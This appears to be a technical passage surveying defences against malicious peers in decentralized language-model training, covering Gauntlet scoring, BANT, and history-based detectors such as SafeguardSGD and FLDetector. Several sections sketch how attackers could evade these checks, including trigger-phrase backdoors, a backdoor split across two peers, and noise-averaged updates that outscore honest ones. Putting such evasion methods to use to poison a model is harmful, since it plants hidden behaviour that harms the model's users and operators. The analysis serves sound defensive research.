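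When one peer accuses another, all peers recompute the disputed gradient and ban whichever of the two was wrong. Some violations, such as a message that never arrived, are visible only to the victim, who can then remove the offender only by leaving as well. Malicious peers therefore can't use this rule to remove more honest peers than they lose.

The checks add traffic on the order of $n^2$ numbers per peer, about 400 for 20 peers, regardless of the model's size. On ALBERT-large, a language model, clipping added less than 3% to the time per step, or less than 4% during an attack.

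In the image-classification experiments, seven of 16 peers were malicious. With strong clipping, training needed only one validator to recover from every attack except A Little Is Enough, which required two. The system usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. The coordinate-wise median, run on a trusted server for comparison, failed to converge even without attackers. This fits the earlier evidence that medians struggle with noisy updates, since each peer used only eight images per step.

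ALBERT-large also recovered from attacks by 7 of 16 peers. In a larger test, in which 31 of 64 peers were malicious, the system banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, but Gorbunov and colleagues ran each of the two attacks only once. They left out A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation because these were hard to carry out efficiently across many machines. These are language-model results, but they cover only cruder attacks, and the peers exchanged gradients at every step.

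### What longer rounds change

Less frequent exchange reduces the traffic per inner step needed to see every update. A dense all-gather uses $n/2$ times as much traffic as ring all-reduce. If a round lasts more than $n/2$ inner steps (10 steps for 20 peers), the all-gather therefore uses less traffic per inner step than ordinary data parallelism with messages of the same size. Butterfly all-reduce uses even less traffic, and the wait for its checks would be short compared with a round of many minutes.

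Gossip with a global Mix1 could also benefit from replacing Mix1's plain average with a checked butterfly exchange. Mix1 has a whole round to finish, so peers could run the exchange without pausing training. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

Validation still takes the same share of total computation, one eighth with two validators among 16 peers, because a validator can skip its own round and repeat another peer's. But detection takes up a larger share of the run. If seven of 16 peers attack in every round, one validator needs about 37 rounds on average to catch them all. That is 0.15% of the 25,000 steps in the image experiment, but 29% of the 128 rounds in the main DiLoCo run. False accusations also waste more computation, since each makes every peer repeat a whole round.

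Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that a new peer should pass a set number of checks before its updates count, so that an attacker cannot easily create many identities. With 20 peers, two validators per round and 10% of peers malicious, ten checks by honest validators would take about 111 rounds. At Covenant-72B's 20 minutes per round, a new peer would work for a day and a half before its updates counted.

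The greatest obstacle is that the protocol compares hashes, which match only if the recomputed result is bit-for-bit identical. The ALBERT peers all used the same type of GPU, and each check covered one gradient. In DiLoCo, the peer's private optimizer state and rounding differences between types of hardware make an exact match much harder. Peers could publish a hash of that state after every round and reveal the state only when a validator selects them. This would stop them from inventing a state afterwards, but the rounding differences would remain.

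## Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

A validator can apply a peer's finished update to the shared model and measure whether the model predicts text better, instead of recomputing the peer's work. This test needs no honest majority, because it scores each update on data instead of comparing it with the other updates. The Templar-1B and Covenant-72B language-model runs both relied on this test.

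### How Gauntlet scores peers

Gauntlet, the scoring system from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, combines an expensive loss test on a few peers with cheap checks on many. In each round, the validator does the following:

1. It picks a random subset of peers and computes each one's LossScore, which is how much the peer's update lowers the loss on a random batch $D$ of training text:
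$$\text{LossScore}_p=L(\theta;D)-L(\theta-c\,\alpha\,\Delta_p;D),\qquad c<1 .$$
2. It ranks the tested peers by LossScore and passes the ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill updates each peer's long-term LossRating.
3. It repeats the loss test on text that it had assigned to that peer for the round. A running average $\mu_p$ moves towards +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text than on random text, and towards −1 if it helps less.
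4. It runs cheap checks on a larger set of peers, which always includes the current contributors. Each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75.
5. It multiplies $\mu_p$ by the LossRating. The $G$ peers with the highest products each get a weight of $1/G$ in the average, and the others get zero.

The system uses rankings because a peer's raw loss score can vary widely between neighbouring rounds, even when its strategy stays the same. Its position relative to other peers is more stable. OpenSkill can also compare peers that the validator never tested in the same round.

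The assigned text is meant to detect copying. A peer that uploads someone else's update, or the same update under several identities, has not trained on its own assigned text. Its update should reduce the loss about equally on assigned and unassigned text, which keeps $\mu_p$ near zero.

The quick checks detect missing uploads, uploads outside the time window and wrong formats, and they compute a synchronisation score. Each peer sends two parameter values from every tensor, and the validator divides their average distance from its own values by the learning rate. DeMo's sign step moves every parameter by exactly one learning rate, so the score estimates how many updates separate the peer's model from the validator's. A peer fails if its score is above 3. SparseLoCo has no sign step, so a score there would not correspond so simply to a number of updates.

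Payments grow with the square of the difference between a peer's score and the lowest score, to discourage participants from splitting their hardware among several identities. This works on peers that want money, but the aggregate gives every selected peer the same weight, so an attacker who wants influence still gains from every extra identity that reaches the top $G$.

### Why the test uses a reduced step

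A step size that suits the average can make an honest update look harmful, because a single update is much noisier than the average. In the earlier noise model with a cosine of 0.1, an honest update has a squared length of 10, with 1 from the shared signal and 9 from noise. The average of 17 such updates has a squared length of only 1.5.

Suppose the loss curves equally in every direction and the signal points straight downhill. The signal then lowers the loss in proportion to the step, while curvature raises it in proportion to the squared step times the squared length of the update. The best step for one update is 6.5 times smaller than the best step for the average. At the average's best step, a single honest update raises the loss, and its LossScore is positive only when $c$ is below about 0.31.

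This agrees with what the Gauntlet paper reports from practice, where larger steps more often produced negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

### Templar-1B

Each of the 20,000 rounds of Templar-1B, the open DeMo run, had 15 contributors. The validator could loss-test only five peers per round.

The finished model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag (choosing plausible sentence endings), 71.4% on PIQA (everyday physics) and 59.2% on ARC-Easy (school science). A centrally trained AdamW model scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9% after the same number of steps. The AdamW model was trained on 120 billion tokens, while the open run used an estimated 100 to 200 billion, because participants could process more text than the standard script did. The comparison therefore shows that open training produced a competitive model, but not that it used data equally well.

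*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* also describes a controlled simulation with three peers. LossRating soon separated a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round from one that trained on the usual 400,000. It also gave a lower rating to a peer whose model was three steps behind. Neither the peer that trained on more tokens nor the one that was behind was trying to deceive the validator.

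With five peers tested per round from a pool of at least 15, a contributor that turns malicious waits three rounds or more on average for its next loss test and has at least a 13% chance of avoiding one for five rounds. Even then, one bad result may not be enough to remove a peer with a strong rating. The checks that need less compute cover every contributor, but they do not measure whether an update harms the model.

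### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B combined Gauntlet with SparseLoCo and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two centrally trained models of similar size. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2. It scored 80.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B and 82.9% for K2. Both of the other models trained on more tokens.

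The final model performed well, so any bad submissions did not ruin its ordinary performance. This is weak evidence that Gauntlet resists attack, because Lidin and colleagues ran no controlled attack and do not report how many submissions were malicious or which checks the rejected ones failed. They say only that Gauntlet filters out submissions that look low-quality or made in bad faith, such as suspected copies.

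The participation figures cannot fill this gap. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted updates and the validator left out 7.5 of them. The run had only 20 places and deliberately kept spare peers to replace any that dropped out, so there was no place for at least 4.4 of the 7.5, regardless of their quality. At most 3.1 per round were left out while a place was open, and slow uploads or crashes could explain many of those. Some of the contributing peers could also have been malicious.

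Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, describes few spikes in the loss and other metrics. The problems it lists are operational. The validator ran out of memory at this scale, which could leave peers out of step with the shared model, and some peers uploaded at the wrong time. The developers revised the reward mechanism to reduce these timing problems.

### Why longer rounds make loss tests cheaper

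Peers made roughly 150,000 submissions over the 6,190 rounds leading to Covenant-72B's final pre-training checkpoint. If they had exchanged updates after every inner step, they would have made about 4.5 million.

Each submission also represents more work. A forward pass costs about a third as much as a training step on the same text. Gauntlet needs four loss measurements per peer, before and after the update on both assigned and random text. If each measurement uses as much text as one inner step, testing a peer costs this share of the peer's own training:

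$$\frac{4}{3H} .$$

That is 133% at $H=1$, so the test takes more compute than the work it checks. It falls to 4.4% at $H=30$ and 0.3% at $H=500$.

In Covenant-72B, each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per inner step and had 20 minutes for 30 inner steps. Lidin and colleagues do not give the size of the validator's test batches, so the table shows estimates for three sizes. The estimates assume that the validator has the same hardware as one peer, and they exclude the time to download and apply the updates.

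| Sequences per loss measurement | One peer | 5 peers | 24 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 s | 22 s | 1.8 min |
| 64 | 18 s | 1.5 min | 7 min |
| 192 | 53 s | 4.4 min | 21 min |

A validator could therefore test every submission in every round with moderately large batches, but finishing before the peers aggregate their updates is harder. Communication took only 70 seconds per round, so waiting for even the smallest tests on 24 peers would more than double that pause. Several validators could share the work. Otherwise the system has to choose contributors partly by their ratings from earlier rounds, and a bad update can enter the model before its test finishes.

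Longer rounds should also make each test more reliable. In the simple model of a round, an update's signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The sampling error of a loss test grows with the update's length. If that length is mostly noise, 30 inner steps improve the test's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$, so the validator needs only a thirtieth as much text for the same reliability. The gain would be smaller in steep directions. None of these papers measures how reliability changes with $H$.

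### What a loss test can miss

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* acknowledges that malicious behaviour may not affect the scores, and that one very bad update may enter the average before the system reacts. Norm scaling limits the damage from an oversized update. A validator could reduce the danger further by testing the combined update before peers adopt it and dropping suspect contributions if the loss jumps.

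**Rare inputs.** A hidden response to a trigger phrase affects the loss only on text that contains the phrase. If one sequence in a million contains it, a test batch of 192 sequences has a 0.02% chance of including it. In *PoTS* (2025), backdoor attacks often succeeded when only 10% of the samples in a batch were poisoned. A peer that trained normally on the other 90% would probably still lower the loss on both random and assigned text. *PoTS* proposes checks on individual training steps of language models, which detected such poisoning in most of the models studied, but a DiLoCo validator does not see those steps.

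Weak attacks are harder to detect in other training systems too. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks the signals passed between peers that each hold different layers of a model. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught attacks that caused large increases in the loss more often than weaker ones.

An attacker can score better than honest peers. The noise in an honest peer's update lowers that peer's LossScore because it moves the model in directions where the loss curves upwards. An attacker could average the uploads of 16 honest peers to remove most of this noise, then use the length the noise took up to push the model in a direction where the loss is flat.

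In the noise model with a cosine of 0.1, this push could be 2.9 times as long as the shared signal without making the update longer than an honest one. At the test step that works best for honest updates, the malicious update would lower the loss 1.8 times as much as an honest update. The peer would still have to train enough on its assigned text to keep $\mu_p$ positive. This calculation assumes equal curvature in all other directions, and nobody has tested the attack on Gauntlet.

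Updates that each lower the loss on their own can raise it when combined. If the loss were convex, averaging these updates at the tested step size would also lower it. But neural network losses are not convex, and the real outer step may be larger than the tested one.

Two malicious peers could exploit this by splitting a backdoor between them. One changes an early layer to detect a trigger, and the other changes a later layer to produce the attacker's response. If the effect depends on the product of the two changes, neither change has any effect alone. Testing the updates together would reveal the backdoor only if the test text contained the trigger.

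*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes CLASP, a method that collects the losses from many different combinations of participants and estimates how each participant changes the loss. The estimate is much like a Shapley value in game theory. The paper demonstrates CLASP on a toy model of the loss. With 20 DiLoCo updates there are about a million combinations, so a validator could test only a small sample.

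In Gauntlet's implementation, the validator with the most cryptocurrency at stake publishes the list of selected peers and the checkpoints that newcomers load. If it is malicious, it can select only its accomplices or distribute an altered checkpoint. Other validators contribute to the payment scores and risk losing their own stakes, but the model still depends on one validator. The text used to test updates also has to stay secret until peers have uploaded them, or an attacker could fit its update to that text.

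*PoCQ* (2026) assigns several validators to each peer by a public rule, so anyone can see who was responsible for checking an update. The validators compare an update's norm or cosine with the median of the other updates they hold, instead of running loss tests. This takes a fraction of a training step, but for DiLoCo it would bring back the problem of comparing honest updates that barely agree.

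### BANT: loss tests with convergence proofs

Gauntlet has no convergence proof. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, provide proofs for related methods that can work even when most peers are malicious. The server holds a small set of trusted examples and measures the loss on them, which it calls the trial loss. If peer $i$'s update lowers the trial loss by $\ell_i$, BANT gives the peer the weight

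$$w_i^{(t)}=(1-\lambda)\,w_i^{(t-1)}+\lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\ell_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\ell_j)} ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly old scores fade. Any update that raises the trial loss is left out of that round entirely.

Suppose three peers start with equal weights and their updates change the trial loss by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.02. With $\lambda=0.5$, their new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The third peer contributes nothing this round but keeps some trust for later rounds, in case it is honest and had a bad batch.

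A second version, AutoBANT, searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss of the combined update. It therefore accounts for interactions between updates, unlike BANT or Gauntlet's individual scores.

The proofs assume a trustworthy server, at least one honest participant (which can be the server), smooth losses, and reasonably similar data across honest peers. They allow attackers to see everything the other peers compute. BANT's main theorem also requires a convex trial loss, but AutoBANT's does not.

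A longer version, *Bant* (2025), extends AutoBANT to several local SGD steps, again assuming a convex trial loss. If data differences between honest peers stay within $\zeta^2$, the average squared gradient over $T$ inner steps is at most

$$\frac{5\Delta_0}{\eta T}+20L^2\eta^2(H-1)\sigma^2+\frac{8L\eta\sigma^2}{h}+\bigl(13+30L\eta(H-1)\bigr)\zeta^2+5\epsilon_N+\frac{5\delta}{\eta} .$$

Here $h$ is the number of honest participants, $\epsilon_N$ is the error from using only $N$ trial examples, and $\delta$ is the error in finding the best weights. The other symbols mean the same as in FedRo's theorem.

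Unlike FedRo's bound, this bound has no term that grows with the malicious share. More attackers loosen it only because fewer honest peers are left to average out the noise. In theory, the run can therefore tolerate a malicious majority, although it may lose most of the benefit of having many peers. If the server is the only honest participant, $h=1$ and the bound is no better than it would be for the server training alone.

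The learning rate must satisfy $\eta\le 1/(25(H-1)L)$, or $1/(725L)$ at $H=30$, which is about as restrictive as FedRo's condition. The last term also grows as the learning rate shrinks, so the server must find the weights very accurately. Molodtsov and colleagues analyse Adam-style scaling separately, with one scaling rule shared by all peers. None of the theorems covers DiLoCo's private AdamW states and outer momentum. The theorems also bound the gradient of the average loss, so they guarantee nothing about rare inputs.

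The experiments are closer to DiLoCo than the theory is. In the main CIFAR-10 test, ten peers each made one full pass over 5,000 images per round, or about 156 local steps at a batch size of 32. The server used 500 trial images. The table gives the final accuracy that *Bant* reports for a ResNet-18 classifier, with the percentage of malicious peers in the headings. Zeno is an earlier method that also scores updates by a trial loss.

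| Method | No attack | Reversed updates, 60% | Random updates, 50% | Inner-product manipulation, 70% | A Little Is Enough, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with averaging | 90.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Centered clipping with mixing | 91.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Zeno | 91.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| BANT | 86.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 72.5% | 85.6% |
| AutoBANT | 90.6% | 78.3% | 89.8% | 66.6% | 88.2% |

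In most of these attacks, at least half the peers are malicious, a condition that rules such as centered clipping are not claimed to withstand. The result for A Little Is Enough is more informative about ordinary conditions, because the older methods failed even though 60% of the peers were honest. BANT's protection reduced accuracy by about four points when nobody attacked.

BANT remained stable with only 100 trial images. AutoBANT failed with 100 and became reliable at about 250, because it can overfit its weights to a small trial set. Without an attack, a round took 18 seconds with averaging, 29 with BANT and 49 with AutoBANT.

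At Covenant-72B's scale, AutoBANT's search would be slow. The main experiments used 75 optimization steps to find the weights, and each step needs a forward and backward pass through the model. With 192 sequences per step, the search would take about 50 minutes on one peer's hardware, two and a half times as long as a round. With 16 sequences it would take about four minutes, but the smaller trial batch might make the weights unstable.

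Molodtsov and colleagues also tested their methods on heart recordings from five hospitals and on a Transformer that ranks search results. They did not train a language model, so BANT's resistance to a malicious majority remains untested on DiLoCo or SparseLoCo pseudo-gradients.

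## Detecting slow malicious drift over few rounds

A malicious peer whose individual updates all look normal can still stand out over time, because it keeps pushing in the same direction while honest noise changes direction from round to round. A detector can look for this pattern in a record of each peer's updates, but in DiLoCo and SparseLoCo the record grows by only one entry per round. Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-parameter model with 2,445 exchanges when peers exchanged updates at every step, and with 163 when they exchanged every 15 steps ($H=15$).

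The three detectors described in detail below come from experiments on image classifiers. The figures for language-model runs are calculations, not measurements.

### Why a rule without memory fails

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* calls a training method permutation-invariant if shuffling the peers' messages within each round leaves the result unchanged. Such methods, which include medians, trimmed means and Krum, retain some error no matter how long training runs. Adding DiLoCo's outer momentum doesn't stop a method from being permutation-invariant, because the momentum buffer stores only combined updates and not which peer sent what.

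A small example shows the problem. Suppose 20 peers report a value for one parameter, and a typical round contains eighteen 0s and two 10s. There are two possible explanations:

- All peers are honest, and each has a 10% chance per round of meeting rare data that produces a 10. The correct average is 1.
- Eighteen honest peers always send 0, and two malicious peers always send 10. The correct average is 0.

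A rule that ignores identity must return the same answer in both cases, so every round it is wrong in at least one of them. A record of what each peer sent quickly distinguishes the cases. If the same two peers send 10 five times in a row, the first explanation is very unlikely, because a given honest peer would do that only once in 100,000 cases.

The theorem states that for any permutation-invariant method there is a problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount of order

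$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\sigma^2$ the gradient noise and $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the loss. This error grows without limit as the loss becomes flatter.

The proof applies only if there are at least $4(1+\log t)$ malicious peers in a run of $t$ rounds. For Covenant-72B's first 3,700 rounds, that means 37 malicious peers, more than the 20 peers the run has room for. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to groups of this size, though it is still a warning.

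### Adding up each peer's updates

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduced SafeguardSGD, which gives the server a memory. Leaving out a scaling factor, it works as follows:

1. The server keeps a running sum $B_i$ of everything peer $i$ has sent since the current window began.
2. It looks for a peer whose sum lies within a distance $R$ of the sums of more than half the peers. This sum becomes the reference.
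3. It expels every peer whose sum lies more than $2R$ from the reference.
4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining peers.

The full method does this for a short and a long window at once. Over $T$ rounds, the sum of an honest peer's noise grows like $\sqrt T$, while the sum of a constant malicious push grows like $T$ and eventually crosses the threshold. Attackers who stay below the threshold can move the model by a total that grows only like $\sqrt T$. For the simpler task of estimating a mean repeatedly, *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) gives a method whose total error grows only with $\log T$.

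Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them malicious. SafeguardSGD's windows covered one and six passes over the training data. When attackers shifted the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, as in A Little Is Enough, SafeguardSGD reached about 92% accuracy, the same as without an attack. Krum and the two kinds of median reached about 22%.

An attack designed for the detector was more effective. The four malicious workers reversed their gradients and scaled them to 0.6 of their length, which kept all four workers below the detector's threshold and lowered accuracy to 89%. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the same attack left accuracy at 60%, compared with 66 to 69% under four standard attacks.

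The choice of threshold is a practical obstacle. The theory uses

$$R=8\sqrt{T\log(16nT/p)}$$

for $n$ peers, in units of the largest possible honest deviation, where $p$ sets the chance of error. With 20 peers and $p=0.05$, a window would have to last about 4,400 rounds to catch even a peer that deviates by the maximum every time. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead set their thresholds by running the task on an honest worker first, which is hardly possible for a 72-billion-parameter model.

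The noise model from earlier sections gives a more favourable estimate. Suppose honest updates lie about $\sigma$ from their average, with independent noise each round, and the operator sets $R$ to the typical distance between two honest sums. A malicious peer that adds the same shift of length $z\sigma$ to the honest average every round is then caught after about $7/z^2$ rounds.

| Attack on 20 peers | Shift per round | Rounds until expulsion |
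|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough, 4 malicious | $0.16\,\sigma$ | 283 |
| A Little Is Enough, 8 malicious | $0.67\,\sigma$ | 16 |
| Min-max, 4 malicious | $1.03\,\sigma$ | 7 |

The detector would miss the smallest shift for all 163 rounds of the $H=15$ run, but would detect it about an eighth of the way through a run with one exchange per step.

Testing the direction of each peer's updates might be faster. The server could subtract the group's average from each update, then take the dot product of each peer's remainder with its remainder from the previous round. This should be near zero for an honest peer, while the smallest shift in the table adds $0.025\,\sigma^2$. If honest noise were spread evenly over 10,000 independent directions, the dot product would vary by only about $0.01\,\sigma^2$, so a few rounds could be enough. Whether this works depends on how many directions the noise in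 real pseudo-gradients spans, and on whether honest peers also differ from the average in lasting ways.

### Predicting a peer's next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each update with a prediction from the same peer's previous one:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+\hat H^t\,(\theta^t-\theta^{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the shared model, and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of the curvature that the server computes from the last ten rounds. In each round, the server divides each peer's distance from the prediction by the total for all peers. A peer's suspicion score is the average of this value over ten rounds. The server then checks whether the scores fall into more than one group. If they do, it splits the peers in two, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training.

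The main tests used 100 or 300 peers, 28% of them malicious, and detection began at round 50. On CIFAR-10 with a coordinate-wise median, a backdoor version of the A Little Is Enough attack succeeded on 95% of triggered images without the detector and 2% with it. The detector found 93% of the malicious peers but also removed 15% of the honest ones.

When attackers adapted their updates to match the predictions, detection became less accurate, but the adapted backdoor was also less effective. If attackers paused, their scores returned to normal because the record covers only ten rounds.

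FLDetector assumes that each peer computes one gradient per round on the same local data, which makes an honest peer predictable. But a DiLoCo peer trains on new text every round. In the noise model with a cosine of 0.1, two successive honest updates differ by about 4.2 times the length of the shared signal. If a malicious peer sends the average of 16 honest updates plus a fixed shift, its successive updates differ by only about 1.1 times that length. FLDetector would then find two groups and remove the honest peers.

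This reversal is an inference for DiLoCo, but Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a variant that scored peers by the length of their updates. In a test on handwritten digits with plain averaging, the variant labelled every honest peer malicious and every malicious peer honest under the A Little Is Enough attack. A detector for DiLoCo should therefore also treat unusually consistent peers as suspicious.

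Later work has found that FLDetector has weaknesses even in the setting it was designed for. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers, and attributes this to differences between the peers' data. The paper proposes identifying attackers after an attack has succeeded, using stored checkpoints and an input that triggers the attack. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that existing detectors often flag honest peers as malicious, and introduces SafeFL, which generates a dataset during training to help identify attackers.

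### Cumulative-sum tests

A cumulative-sum test adds up small signs of misbehaviour until they cross a threshold. Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, apply one to federated learning in their method FedRR:

1. During 50 rounds that are assumed to be free of attacks, the server finds the few directions that explain most of the variation in the updates.
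2. In every later round, it measures how much of each peer's update lies outside those directions.
3. It ranks the peers by this amount and converts each rank to a score $Z$, which follows a standard normal distribution if all peers are honest and have similar data.
4. It updates each peer's total, $S\leftarrow\max(0,\ S+Z-d/2)$, and raises an alarm when a total exceeds a threshold.

With ranks, we can predict the false-alarm rate without knowing how large honest updates should be. With five peers and $d=0.5$, a threshold of 3.28 gives one false alarm every 30 rounds on average.

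In the test, peers trained a digit classifier with 4.3 million parameters. Each peer made three passes over its own data per round, which is roughly 280 local steps if the 60,000 images were split equally. The rounds were therefore as long as in many DiLoCo runs. The detector found the one malicious peer after four to five rounds on average. A version that ranked peers by the length of the whole update needed about eight rounds to detect poisoned data and 22 to detect noise added to the parameters.

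These attackers were easy to spot. A peer that ranks first of five in every round has an average score of 1.40 and would cross the threshold after three or four rounds, so the malicious peer must have ranked first most of the time. The false-alarm rate was also high, at about five per 163 rounds. Because DiLoCo's cosines are low, most of an honest update may lie outside any small set of directions. An attacker who averages away the noise would then rank low and never raise an alarm.

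Relying on measurements that participants supply can also delay detection. Normally, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, but *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) shows that one compromised sensor is enough to make the delay grow in direct proportion to that time. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks each peer's reported loss over time and catches a peer that starts to falsify it. A peer that reported a plausible loss but sent a harmful update might escape detection, so a validator should measure the losses itself.

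### How many rounds a detector needs

Suppose a test statistic has the same standard deviation for every peer, and an attack shifts its mean by $s$ standard deviations. Averaging over $m$ independent rounds makes the shift $s\sqrt m$ times as large as the remaining noise. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, this has to reach $1.645+0.842$, so

$$m=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{s}\right)^2 .$$

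This comes to 99 rounds at a quarter of a standard deviation, 25 at half, and 7 at a full standard deviation.

The 25-round requirement is for one test of one peer. If an operator tests 20 honest peers this way, the chance of accusing at least one is 64%. Keeping that chance at 5% raises the requirement to 54 rounds. The operator also doesn't know when an attack will start, so they have to keep testing, which raises the number of rounds further.

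The next table uses a cumulative-sum test for a shift of half a standard deviation. The thresholds allow a 5% chance of at least one false alarm among 20 peers over the whole run. The values come from a standard approximation for normally distributed scores.

| Run | Exchanges | Threshold | Average delay in rounds | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 million parameters, $H=1$ | 2,445 | 22 | 86 | 3.5% |
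| 512 million parameters, $H=15$ | 163 | 17 | 64 | 39% |
| Covenant-72B, $H=30$ | 6,190 | 24 | 93 | 1.5% |

Covenant-72B has enough rounds for this kind of test, although 93 rounds at 20 minutes each take 31 hours. A small run with long rounds has too few.

The figure for $H=1$ is optimistic for DeMo, whose momentum keeps successive messages from being independent evidence.

### Whether longer rounds hide or expose an attacker

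How hard slow drift is to detect over few rounds depends on how the attacker behaves. One case is a peer that adds the same small bias at every inner step, for example by training on poisoned data. If peers have similar data, the ratio of bias to noise grows by a factor of $\sqrt H$ over a round of $H$ inner steps. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations at $H=1$ becomes 1.9 at $H=15$. A test tuned to that larger shift needs about six rounds, or roughly 85 inner steps, which is the same number of steps as at $H=1$ because the total evidence is unchanged. The only added delay is the wait for the current round to end.

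A peer that writes its own messages can instead keep every message at 0.5 standard deviations for any $H$. At $H=15$, each hidden push is 3.9 times as large as at $H=1$, because the noise that hides it is larger. The table gives the attacker's total movement in units of one push at $H=1$.

| | $H=1$ | $H=15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the run if nobody detects it | 2,445 | 631 |
| Total before detection, on average | 86 | 248 |

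Longer rounds cut what this attacker can do by about three quarters if the run has no detector. If it has one, longer rounds let the attacker move the model almost three times as far before the first alarm. Longer rounds therefore protect a run that keeps no records, but they make records less useful. Outer momentum adds to the damage when an alarm comes late.

Long rounds also reduce the number of identities an attacker needs to avoid detection. An attacker who switches to a new identity whenever detection is close would need about 28 identities for the $H=1$ run and only three for the $H=15$ run.

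### What makes a peer's record unreliable

EDiT's test of update length fails when the normal length changes, and so does any comparison with a peer's own past updates. A detector that first sets a baseline, as FedRR does, would have based it on an atypical phase if it had used Covenant-72B's 50 warm-up rounds.

Comparing peers within the same round avoids much of this problem, because a new learning rate affects them all. A detector could also correct for the schedule by adapting a method from *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which changes the length of DiLoCo's rounds during training. To compare rounds of different lengths, *AutoLoCo* divides the typical update length by the sum of the inner learning rates in the round. Applying this to each peer's update would overcorrect when noise dominates. Doubling the round would then make an update only 1.4 times as long, so every honest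 peer's corrected update would look 29% too short.

**Error feedback.** A SparseLoCo peer removes a value from its buffer after sending it, so its next message mostly contains other coordinates, and one message barely helps predict the next. Running sums of messages work better because the buffer eventually releases much of what it held back. If the buffer did not decay, the sum of a peer's messages would equal the sum of its pseudo-gradients minus whatever was still in the buffer. The sums still take many rounds to fill in, since at a density of 1.56% a peer sends each coordinate only two or three times on average in 163 rounds.

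**Changing identities.** Memory across rounds helps only if peers keep the same identity, and Lidin and colleagues let peers join and leave freely in Covenant-72B. With about 17 contributors per round and at least 70 participants in all, the average participant contributed to at most about 1,500 rounds, well above the 93 that the test needs. But the average doesn't show how many participants stayed only briefly, and an attacker can choose to do so. Gauntlet's long-term OpenSkill ratings also depend on lasting identities, and they record a peer's effect on the loss, not the direction of its updates.

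SafeguardSGD can reset its list of trusted workers at regular intervals, so it can cope when honest and malicious workers swap identities between windows. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* points out that resetting makes the method sensitive to the choice of window, and that permanently expelling suspected workers is risky.

An honest peer with unusual text pushes in the same direction every round, as a slow attacker does. Suppose its data shift the test statistic by 0.1 standard deviations each round. After 93 rounds, the accumulated shift is about one standard deviation of the accumulated noise, too small to flag. After 6,190 rounds it is almost eight, and a detector that sums over all rounds would almost certainly expel the peer. Limiting the window to a few hundred rounds prevents this, but the detector would then also miss an attacker whose push is equally small.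 This conflict is milder in SparseLoCo's usual setting, where all peers draw on similar text.
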